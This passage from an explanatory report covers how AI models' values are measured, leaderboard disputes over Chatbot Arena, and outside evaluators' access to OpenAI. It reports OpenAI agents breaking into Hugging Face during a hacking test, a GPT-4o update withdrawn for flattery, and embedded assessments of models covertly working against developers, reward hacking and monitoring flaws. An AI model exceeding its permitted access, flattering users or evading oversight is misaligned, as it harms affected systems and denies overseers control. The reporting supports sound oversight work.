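The models were also inconsistent on a more realistic task. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters from job applicants in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which they preferred. The preferences changed when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Asking for reasons greatly changed their preferences between long-term and short-term attitudes, but hardly affected their preferences about hierarchy.

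The clearest example concerns the value of human lives. In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between saving people in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar choices on a four-point scale and also found a hierarchy. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, for all 11 countries.

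Khan and colleagues conclude that the original test created much of the apparent bias. This is a fair criticism of calling the bias a settled preference. But forced choices may still matter in practice, because a system that has to decide which of two patients a hospital should treat first can't answer "no preference". A company that wanted to look fair would publish results from the five-point version, while a critic might publish results from the four-point version, and both results would be real.

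#### Later tests

More recent studies mostly find that the way answers are presented matters, but they differ on how much. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models on three sets of factual questions and three sets of questions about opinions and values. It measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that produced the model's most frequent answer. If a model answers "agree" to six out of eight versions, its consistency is 0.75.

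| Change to the question | Consistency on factual questions | Consistency on opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Different order of answers | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different labels, such as 1, 2, 3 for A, B, C | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The models were less consistent on opinions than on facts under every kind of change. Reordering the answers reduced consistency a lot, while rewording had little effect. With four options, consistency cannot fall below 0.25, so a score of 0.328 suggests the models were choosing almost at random.

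This last figure looks too low. A competent model should find the right answer to a factual question wherever it appears in the list, but the factual questions also scored below 0.5. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched up answers after changing the labels, but their methods section doesn't say whether they did so for opinion questions after changing the order. If they compared letters instead of content, a model that kept choosing "agree" would count as inconsistent whenever "agree" moved from B to C. The results for wording, labels and layout don't have this problem.

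Other experiments found smaller effects. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had models predict how individual people would answer World Values Survey questions. Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of the predictions from Claude Sonnet and 22.6% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian views, found that reversing the options moved the average score across models by 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero.

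These results are compatible. If reversing the order moves 10 of a model's 100 answers towards agreement and 10 away from it, a fifth of the answers change but the average does not. An overall score can therefore be fairly reliable when individual answers are not, so a claim about a single survey question needs more checking than a claim about an average. AuAu's scores also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. An authoritarian system prompt moved most models from disagreeing to agreeing, and it affected Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 the most.

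Researchers can easily measure how much a model's answers change with the layout of a questionnaire. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, can automatically reverse or shuffle the questions and answer options, and remove the "don't know" option or the middle option of a scale. Reporting the average and range over several orders would show readers whether a gap between two models is larger than the effect of the layout. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and answer orders and found that their main results held.

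Researchers also have to separate the effect of a change, such as asking in another language, from the ordinary randomness in a model's answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the Political Compass four times in each of three languages. It left some randomness switched on, because otherwise a model would give almost the same answers every time. If a model's score differs more between languages than between repeats in one language, the language probably matters.

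Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their method before running a test, as many social scientists do, and invite others to look for ways the result fails. They also say that their experiments are narrow and do not show that surveys of models are worthless.

### Comparing models with different societies

The SAIA benchmark, published in a journal in April 2026, would regularly compare AI values with those of different countries. Its 2025 preprint, *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa), began with a narrower comparison of people's and models' answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. GPT-4 was the most positive about AGI. Commercial models were more positive than open-source ones, and the gap between commercial models and the three samples of people was wider.

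In Springer Nature Communities' *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, one of the researchers explains the plan for SAIA. Testers would select values from the World Values Survey, ask AI systems about them in a standard way and compare the replies with national samples. They would ask the questions from several perspectives and repeat them over time, so that regulators could see whether models were drifting away from a country's values. The researcher acknowledges that the framework is "not yet fully operationalized". It is a proposal with a pilot study on one topic, and a regulator in Spain or Singapore can't yet use it to find out how closely a current model matches people there.

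The researcher also says that the first journal to consider the paper rejected it in 2024. The editor handling it worked for a company whose model the study tested, the reviewers' comments did not clearly oppose publication, and the journal did not reply to a complaint. This is only the researcher's account, and journals reject most papers for ordinary reasons. But an editor with that job should have passed the paper to someone else, because companies can influence public measurement through the people who review it as well as through funding.

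Tunguz reports on his blog that *The Economist* put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models and placed them on a map alongside countries. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Most of the models landed on the self-expression side, and many were far from most countries. They were also far apart from one another, so saying that "AI" has Western values leaves out differences between products.

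*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) describes an earlier Harvard study, "Which Humans?", which similarly found that a model's answers to the World Values Survey were closest to those of Western societies.

A model's own answers are easy to confuse with its predictions about people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models estimated the moral values of different nations. The models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of others. Agnew, CIP's research director, says a related CIP project uses answers from Global Dialogues to check how well models predict the responses of particular groups.

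Ranking models by error alone can also favor a model that doesn't distinguish between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave different countries very similar scores, close to the middle of nearly every scale. Suppose the true scores of two countries on some value are 40 and 60. A model that answers 50 for both is off by 10 each time. A model that answers 25 and 75 is off by 15 each time, so it ranks lower even though it puts the countries in the right order. The paper therefore also takes into account how far a model's answers are from the global average.

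### Public votes on answers

Survey-based scores need a human answer to every question. Another approach shows people two answers from different models and asks which they prefer. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers created in 2023 and that is now called Arena. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. People have submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons, according to The Next Web (2026).

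Some models on Arena face stronger opponents than others, so Arena ranks them with the Bradley–Terry model instead of by how often they win. This method is closely related to item response theory, with the opposing AI model in place of the dilemma. Each AI model has a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one should beat the other. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, ignoring ties. If model X is 100 points ahead of Y and Y is 100 points ahead of Z, the method predicts that X will beat Z about 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared X and Z.

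This prediction requires preferences to fit a single ranking and the comparisons to be an unbiased sample of each model's performance. The second requirement became the main issue in a 2025 dispute over the site.

A high score shows that Arena's visitors liked a model's replies, but not that the model shares their views. They may have voted for a clear explanation, a friendly tone or the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. It is also not known how well these visitors represent the public.

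### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, visitors to Arena learned that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the site was not the one Meta had released, but one customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said it would add the publicly released version.

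Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Arena let companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs in that period. The later conference version doesn't name Meta, but says that the company with 27 versions made one public, and that it ranked second.

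#### How much private testing helps

Choosing the best of several scores favours whichever version scored high by chance. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on a score is about 20 points either way. If a company entered ten identical copies of a model, the highest score would on average be about 17 points too high, rising to about 22 points with 27 copies.

Singh and colleagues simulated a company testing versions that also differed in quality, and reported larger gains. Their paper is inconsistent about the size, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

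In a test that was also run on the real site, two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The first gap is well within the margin of error. The second is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows how much a company can gain by testing two good candidates and releasing the one voters prefer.

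Arena replied that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this would disappear as new people voted. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is good, and that any large gain must come from a better model.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena's 11 points are close to what luck alone would produce with that many votes, and collecting fresh votes removes that luck. The larger figures also include real differences between versions, which fresh votes don't remove. But a version that does better on Arena, such as Meta's customised model, is better at pleasing Arena's voters and may not be a better assistant for anyone else.

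Willison thought Arena's first response missed the most interesting point. If companies can test dozens of versions and quietly drop the weaker ones, they have an incentive to optimise for the site's voters, and the public never learns how many versions they tried to get a high score.

#### Who gets the data

Companies that take part in Arena can also collect visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. In one experiment, training a model on data that was 70% from Arena raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

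The two sides also gave very different figures for open models, which anyone can download. Arena said the paper put their share of the total at only 8.8%, and that the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement concerned definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models whose developers release the finished model but not everything behind it, for a combined 38.6%.

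#### What changed

Arena's current rules, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), address several of the complaints. A company that shows a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena will remove the model from the rankings if the released version is different. Scores that include votes from private testing stay marked as preliminary until enough new people have voted. Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired. It has also released its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work.

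The rules still let any company test several private versions, "subject to our system's constraints", with no fixed limit. Arena shares those results only with the company, which can withdraw a version before it has enough votes. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Private testing remains normal practice. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit" before its release.

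Both sides had interests in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, which the paper discloses. Arena now sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web. The companies at the top of its public rankings may therefore be among its best customers, which resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, where polluting plants paid the auditors who measured their emissions. This doesn't show that Arena adjusts its rankings to suit them, but it makes it more important that outsiders can rerun the calculations, which they can't do for private tests.

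### Prolific's leaderboards

Prolific, the paid-survey company that CIP uses, publishes rival rankings. Its main one, HUMAINE, tries to fix a problem with Arena, where the rankings depend on whoever turns up to vote. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, describes how 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models in multi-turn conversations. Prolific recruited them across 22 demographic groups. Participants judged the models on five qualities, and the researchers weighted the results to match the census.

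Weighting votes to match the population can change which model wins. Suppose people over 55 are 10% of a site's voters but 40% of the adult population. If 30% of them prefer model X to model Y, and 55% of younger people do, then X wins with 52.5% of the unweighted votes but loses with 45% after weighting. This could happen in practice, because an earlier version of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* found that age accounted for more of the differences in preference than any other characteristic.

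HUMAINE uses an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. It estimates preferences for each group, but pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall result. An earlier version had 21,352 comparisons of 27 models, so each model appeared about 1,580 times. An age group with a fifth of the participants would have seen each model only about 320 times, too few to rank similar models reliably without using other groups' answers. Pulling estimates towards the overall result may make a group with very unusual tastes look more typical than it is.

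Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both versions, with a probability of about 96 or 97% of being the true favourite. Google has since released several newer models, so the ranking is now more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to choosing a chatbot. Repeating a study with thousands of paid participants is slow and expensive, while Arena can add a new model in days because its voters are unpaid.

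| | Arena | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Any visitor, unpaid | Paid participants in the US and UK, weighted to the census |
| What they judge | Which of two replies they prefer | Conversations of several turns, on five qualities |
| Speed of updates | Continuous | Occasional large rounds |
| Data that outsiders can get | Ranking code and some of the votes | The human feedback dataset |
| What the organisation sells | Evaluations for AI developers and businesses | Access to people who answer questions |

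Prolific's commercial interest differs from Arena's. It doesn't make a chatbot and has no obvious reason to want Google to win, but it sells access to human participants, so it has a reason to persuade people that good measurement requires choosing them carefully. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* makes this argument, and compares HUMAINE favourably with technical tests while offering the company's own "diverse, representative pool" of participants. The argument may well be right, but Prolific would probably make it either way. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the announcement of the results, links to the downloadable human feedback data, so a sceptic could rerun the analysis without the weighting to see how much it changed the ranking.

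Prolific has two other rankings on its *Leaderboards* page. One tests how models behave under pressure in 904 scenarios on subjects such as honesty, manipulation and scheming. It is closer to a test of safety than of public opinion. In the other, members of the public judge health advice from AI, and practising clinicians check the same models.

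## Outside access to models and company records

Developers control who can test their models and read their records. Anyone can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI lets only a few invited assessors read its training records. Assessors with deeper access can answer harder questions about alignment, but they usually face more conditions on what they may publish.

### Levels of access

| What the outsider can use | Question it can answer | What the developer can still withhold |
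|---|---|---|
| The public product | What does an ordinary user get? | Hidden instructions, the version behind each reply |
| A programming interface | How does one version answer the same questions many times over? | Unreleased versions, private reasoning, the product's added instructions |
| Unreleased or modified models | How does a model behave before release, or without some safeguards? | Other versions, the final configuration, permission to publish |
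| Usage data | What do people really ask, and how does the model respond? | Conversations outside the sample, details that identify users |
| Training and test records | Why does the model answer as it does, and what did the company know? | Records outside the agreed scope, evidence it considers confidential |

Testing the public product is the right way to find out what ChatGPT tells a voter or a patient, but it is hard to do systematically. The developer adds hidden instructions, may draw on a person's earlier conversations and may switch between models. If two testers ask about immigration and get different answers, they can't tell whether the cause is chance, memory or a different model.

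A programming interface lets a tester choose a model version and question it automatically. Asking all 2,556 questions in GlobalOpinionQA in four answer orders, 20 times each, would take 204,480 requests and cost about $200 at a tenth of a cent per request. Comparing a released model with public opinion therefore rarely requires deeper access. But these tests leave out the instructions a product adds to the model, so a chatbot built on it may answer differently.

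Some outsiders can test model versions that the public never sees. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation. Similar access could help researchers who study a model's values tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it.

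Tests done before release may not describe the product people get. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5 but could not verify its final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI says its own outside testing confirmed the safeguards worked. A survey of an early version would have the same weakness if the developer changed the model before launch.

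Rival developers can also give each other special access. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off. Anthropic chose its own tests for OpenAI's models, including some for sycophancy. A rival has little reason to hide a competitor's faults, but each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models.

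### Studying private records

Usage data is harder to share because it contains users' conversations. An outside team could write a program that counts how often a chatbot gives its own opinion when someone asks about abortion. The developer would run the program on its own computers and return only the totals, so the team would never see a conversation. But the team would have to trust the developer to run the program on the right records.

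Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats the model owner's and the evaluator's need for privacy from each other as a single problem, and explores solutions that use cryptography and special hardware.

Some of these methods already work on a small scale. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also reports that in April the industry consortium MLCommons described its safety test, AILuminate, as privately administered, with spare questions to swap in later. In an accompanying post, Google DeepMind researchers said Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The same approach could keep Frazier and Reddie's panel questions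 secret for more than one round.

Training records, which include instructions to raters and the rules for rewarding answers, are the least accessible to outsiders. They might explain why a model flatters people or favours one side. Outsiders often lack simpler information too. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI 0 on disclosure of how it acquired the training data for o3 and o4-mini. The company had named only broad categories, such as public internet text and information from users.

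### Terms of use and withdrawn models

Even the public product comes with restrictions. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms prohibited people from extracting output automatically, bypassing safety measures or using output to develop competing models. A team that used a script to run GlobalOpinionQA on ChatGPT as users see it would break the terms, and typing the questions by hand at one a minute would take about 43 hours per round.

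The rule on safety measures affects people who look for dangerous behaviour. A company has good reason for the rule, because a criminal and a researcher may send the same prompts. But a researcher who loses an account partway through a study may be unable to finish it.

Marcus and Southen (2024) showed in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film scenes. They report that Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and again after he opened a new account and published more.

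Models also change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave OpinionQA's survey questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version gave an opinion about 98% of the time, but the June version mostly declined to answer, giving an opinion 22% of the time. A measurement of GPT-4's politics from March would have been out of date three months later. The researchers could make this comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions.

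Developers eventually withdraw old versions of their models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, a programming model that many academic papers had used. After researchers complained, it kept access open for them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for as long as the company exists. Outside researchers could then test those models later, but only with Anthropic's permission. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with published weights, such as Apertus.

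### Protection for researchers

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) address these obstacles in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They compare AI with software security, where companies invite outsiders to report faults, often pay them and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. They propose three changes for general-purpose AI.

The first change is a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers. On the form, they would identify the model version, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that the behaviour violates. The second is for developers to set up disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a legal *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. The third is a way to send reports to every affected company, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often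 works on others.

Many of the same people had proposed a second kind of protection in 2024, a technical safe harbour that would stop companies from suspending good-faith researchers' accounts. A promise not to sue would not have restored Southen's account. Under the proposal, an independent body could, for example, approve researchers in advance or review suspensions.

Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop run by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence wanted more legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. Staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft took part. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, warned against copying software security practices too closely, because AI systems behave unpredictably and it is hard to trace how they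 cause harm.

These proposals fit opinion research imperfectly. A form for reporting which policy a model violated works well when the model reveals someone's address, but less well when its answers about policing are closer to the views of wealthy people than poor people, because there may be no rule against this. A safe harbour for measuring how well models agree with people would have to protect the survey itself, whether or not it found a flaw.

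### Pledges of deeper access

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from another non-profit to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and said these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

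They needed help because of the amount of material. If an assessor reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misconduct, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1% of transcripts. Showing that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 would require reading about 30,000 transcripts.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, also each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept their devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently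 disclose what it had removed.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI and promised "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

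On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. An external audit of safety controls is a smaller commitment than the employee-like access Altman promised, so OpenAI could meet the accord's terms without keeping his promise.

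In October METR said that assessors running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic had already given METR researchers employee-level access, but does not give the terms of that access.

### Who sees what inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR's part concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The following description of the work comes from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

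| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
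| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Six Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI will spend four months assessing AI safety. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it could be unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview,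 though Apollo can suggest candidates.

According to rules quoted by the blogger thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects those conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an employee said that a training run rewarded a model for hiding mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so, but readers may never learn what the employee said.

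Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for outside access. From early December, Transluce staff can examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task), and run some of their own. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

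Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This weakens the report where outsiders most need help, since they can test released models themselves. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

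### Promise and practice

Critics mostly accept that the four organisations are credible, but object to the terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks access to employees matters because they tell assessors what the assessments have missed. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

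This could discourage the people with the most to say. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but they also know from working there how such arrangements operate.

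Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gave each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The terms it quotes support much of the complaint, but its conclusion that the assessments are not independent is too broad. An assessor that writes its own conclusions and can report refusals has some independence, even if it can't choose what to look at.

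OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Some caution is legitimate, because an outsider who works at several AI companies could carry trade secrets between them, and training records may contain users' conversations. These risks justify secure devices and a check on assessors' conflicts of interest, but they don't explain why METR's assessment covers only one training run.

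By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the agreed scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour.

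The dispute is recent, and these reports include little of OpenAI's side. But it shows the value of letting assessors describe the conditions they work under. METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions in the summer, whereas Apollo could tell the public about the narrower scope within weeks.

None of the four assessments measures agreement with public views. Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest because it concerns how models treat people, but it still uses OpenAI's own alignment tests as its standard. An embedded assessor could do more, such as reading the internal review of OpenAI's collective alignment survey and reporting the reasons for each rejection without publishing confidential plans.

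### Who pays the evaluators

Public money can pay for some of this work, as it does at the UK's AI Security Institute, but most of the organisations inside OpenAI rely on other funding. Transluce, a non-profit, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, though the companies have given it free access to models and computing credits.

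Donations are hard to get. Apollo Research said in its *18 Month Update* (2024) that it was still looking for long-term philanthropic commitments of at least a million dollars and that its leaders spent much of their time raising funds. It was also working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo now promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. AI developers are natural customers for it, so a critical report could lose Apollo sales.

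Goodfire is a company, and its work for OpenAI looks most like ordinary contracting. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Its refusal suggests that it values its independence, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward.

An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. If Transluce's first report embarrasses OpenAI, the company could offer less access next time or invite another assessor. Transluce may ignore that pressure, and publishing its requests and OpenAI's refusals will make any reduction in access easier to see.

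The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests one remedy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside board could assign assessors and pay them a set fee. Developers could then no longer choose their own assessors, but few organisations have the skills to inspect a training run, so the board would often have only two or three candidates. The fund would also need some authority over developers, because otherwise they could refuse entry to assessors they disliked.

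Standards could also help. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators need. MINT Research describes a framework from AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched in January 2026. The framework defines four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to checks strong enough for an international treaty. Such a scale would help readers tell a six-week pilot from a full audit, even if a company calls both "independent".

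### Meta's 2020 election study

Social media researchers have already worked inside a company on its terms. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let a team of outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. They registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta's staff kept and processed the raw data, and the academics worked with versions that did not identify users.

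In one experiment, researchers showed some consenting users the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by the algorithm. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had hardly changed after three months. No outsider could have run this experiment, because only Meta could alter the feed.

The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for future collaborations. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed it, and Meta knew far more about its data and systems than they did.

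The next year, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, during the experiment. The changes reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so users who kept the normal algorithm may have seen a better feed than usual. The results may therefore not apply to the algorithm people had before or after the changes. AI assessors face a similar risk if a developer changes a model's training or system prompt during their work. An agreement could require the developer to give them a dated list of every such change.

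Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can now request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides whether the request is justified. The company can object, but it doesn't choose the researchers. Legislators wrote the rule with social networks and search engines in mind, and extending it to records of chatbot use would go further than anything OpenAI has offered.

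### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out more detailed measures, including outside evaluation in many cases. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. The Act defines the risks broadly, to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, but the code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

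California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It protects employees who report serious dangers but does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

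An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups in hiring and other employment decisions, even unintentionally. This comes closer to regulating a model's values than the rules on catastrophic risk do, because an employer could break the law by using a model that consistently favors one kind of applicant. But the law sets a standard that applies whatever the majority thinks.

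Courts can also order companies to produce records they would prefer to keep private, which embedded assessors cannot do. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and OpenAI will contest what it has to hand over.

None of these laws requires a developer to find out whether its model agrees with the public, or to let anyone else do so. A 2025 US executive order on federal purchasing comes closer, because it tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet part of this requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations, which gives some developers a reason to release records about their models' political behaviour. However, officials judge whether a model is neutral,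 and they don't have to ask the public what it considers neutral.

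## Whom the public trusts to test AI

Officials, company staff and a few invited evaluators now judge AI models, and pollsters have begun to ask which of them people trust. The questions often mix up three separate jobs: regulating AI, testing models for danger, and judging whether a model's answers reflect people's values. Regulating a model or testing it for danger doesn't show whether people share its values. Most polls cover who should regulate AI, a few cover who should test for danger, and none of those below covers who should judge a model's values.

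### Testing for danger

Gallup asked Americans separately who should run safety tests on AI before release and who should write the rules. For the tests, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These figures add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one answer. For the rules, 54% wanted the government to write them and 53% wanted companies to write a shared set, but only 16% would let each company write its own. Support for companies testing their own models was more than twice as high as support for companies each writing their own rules.

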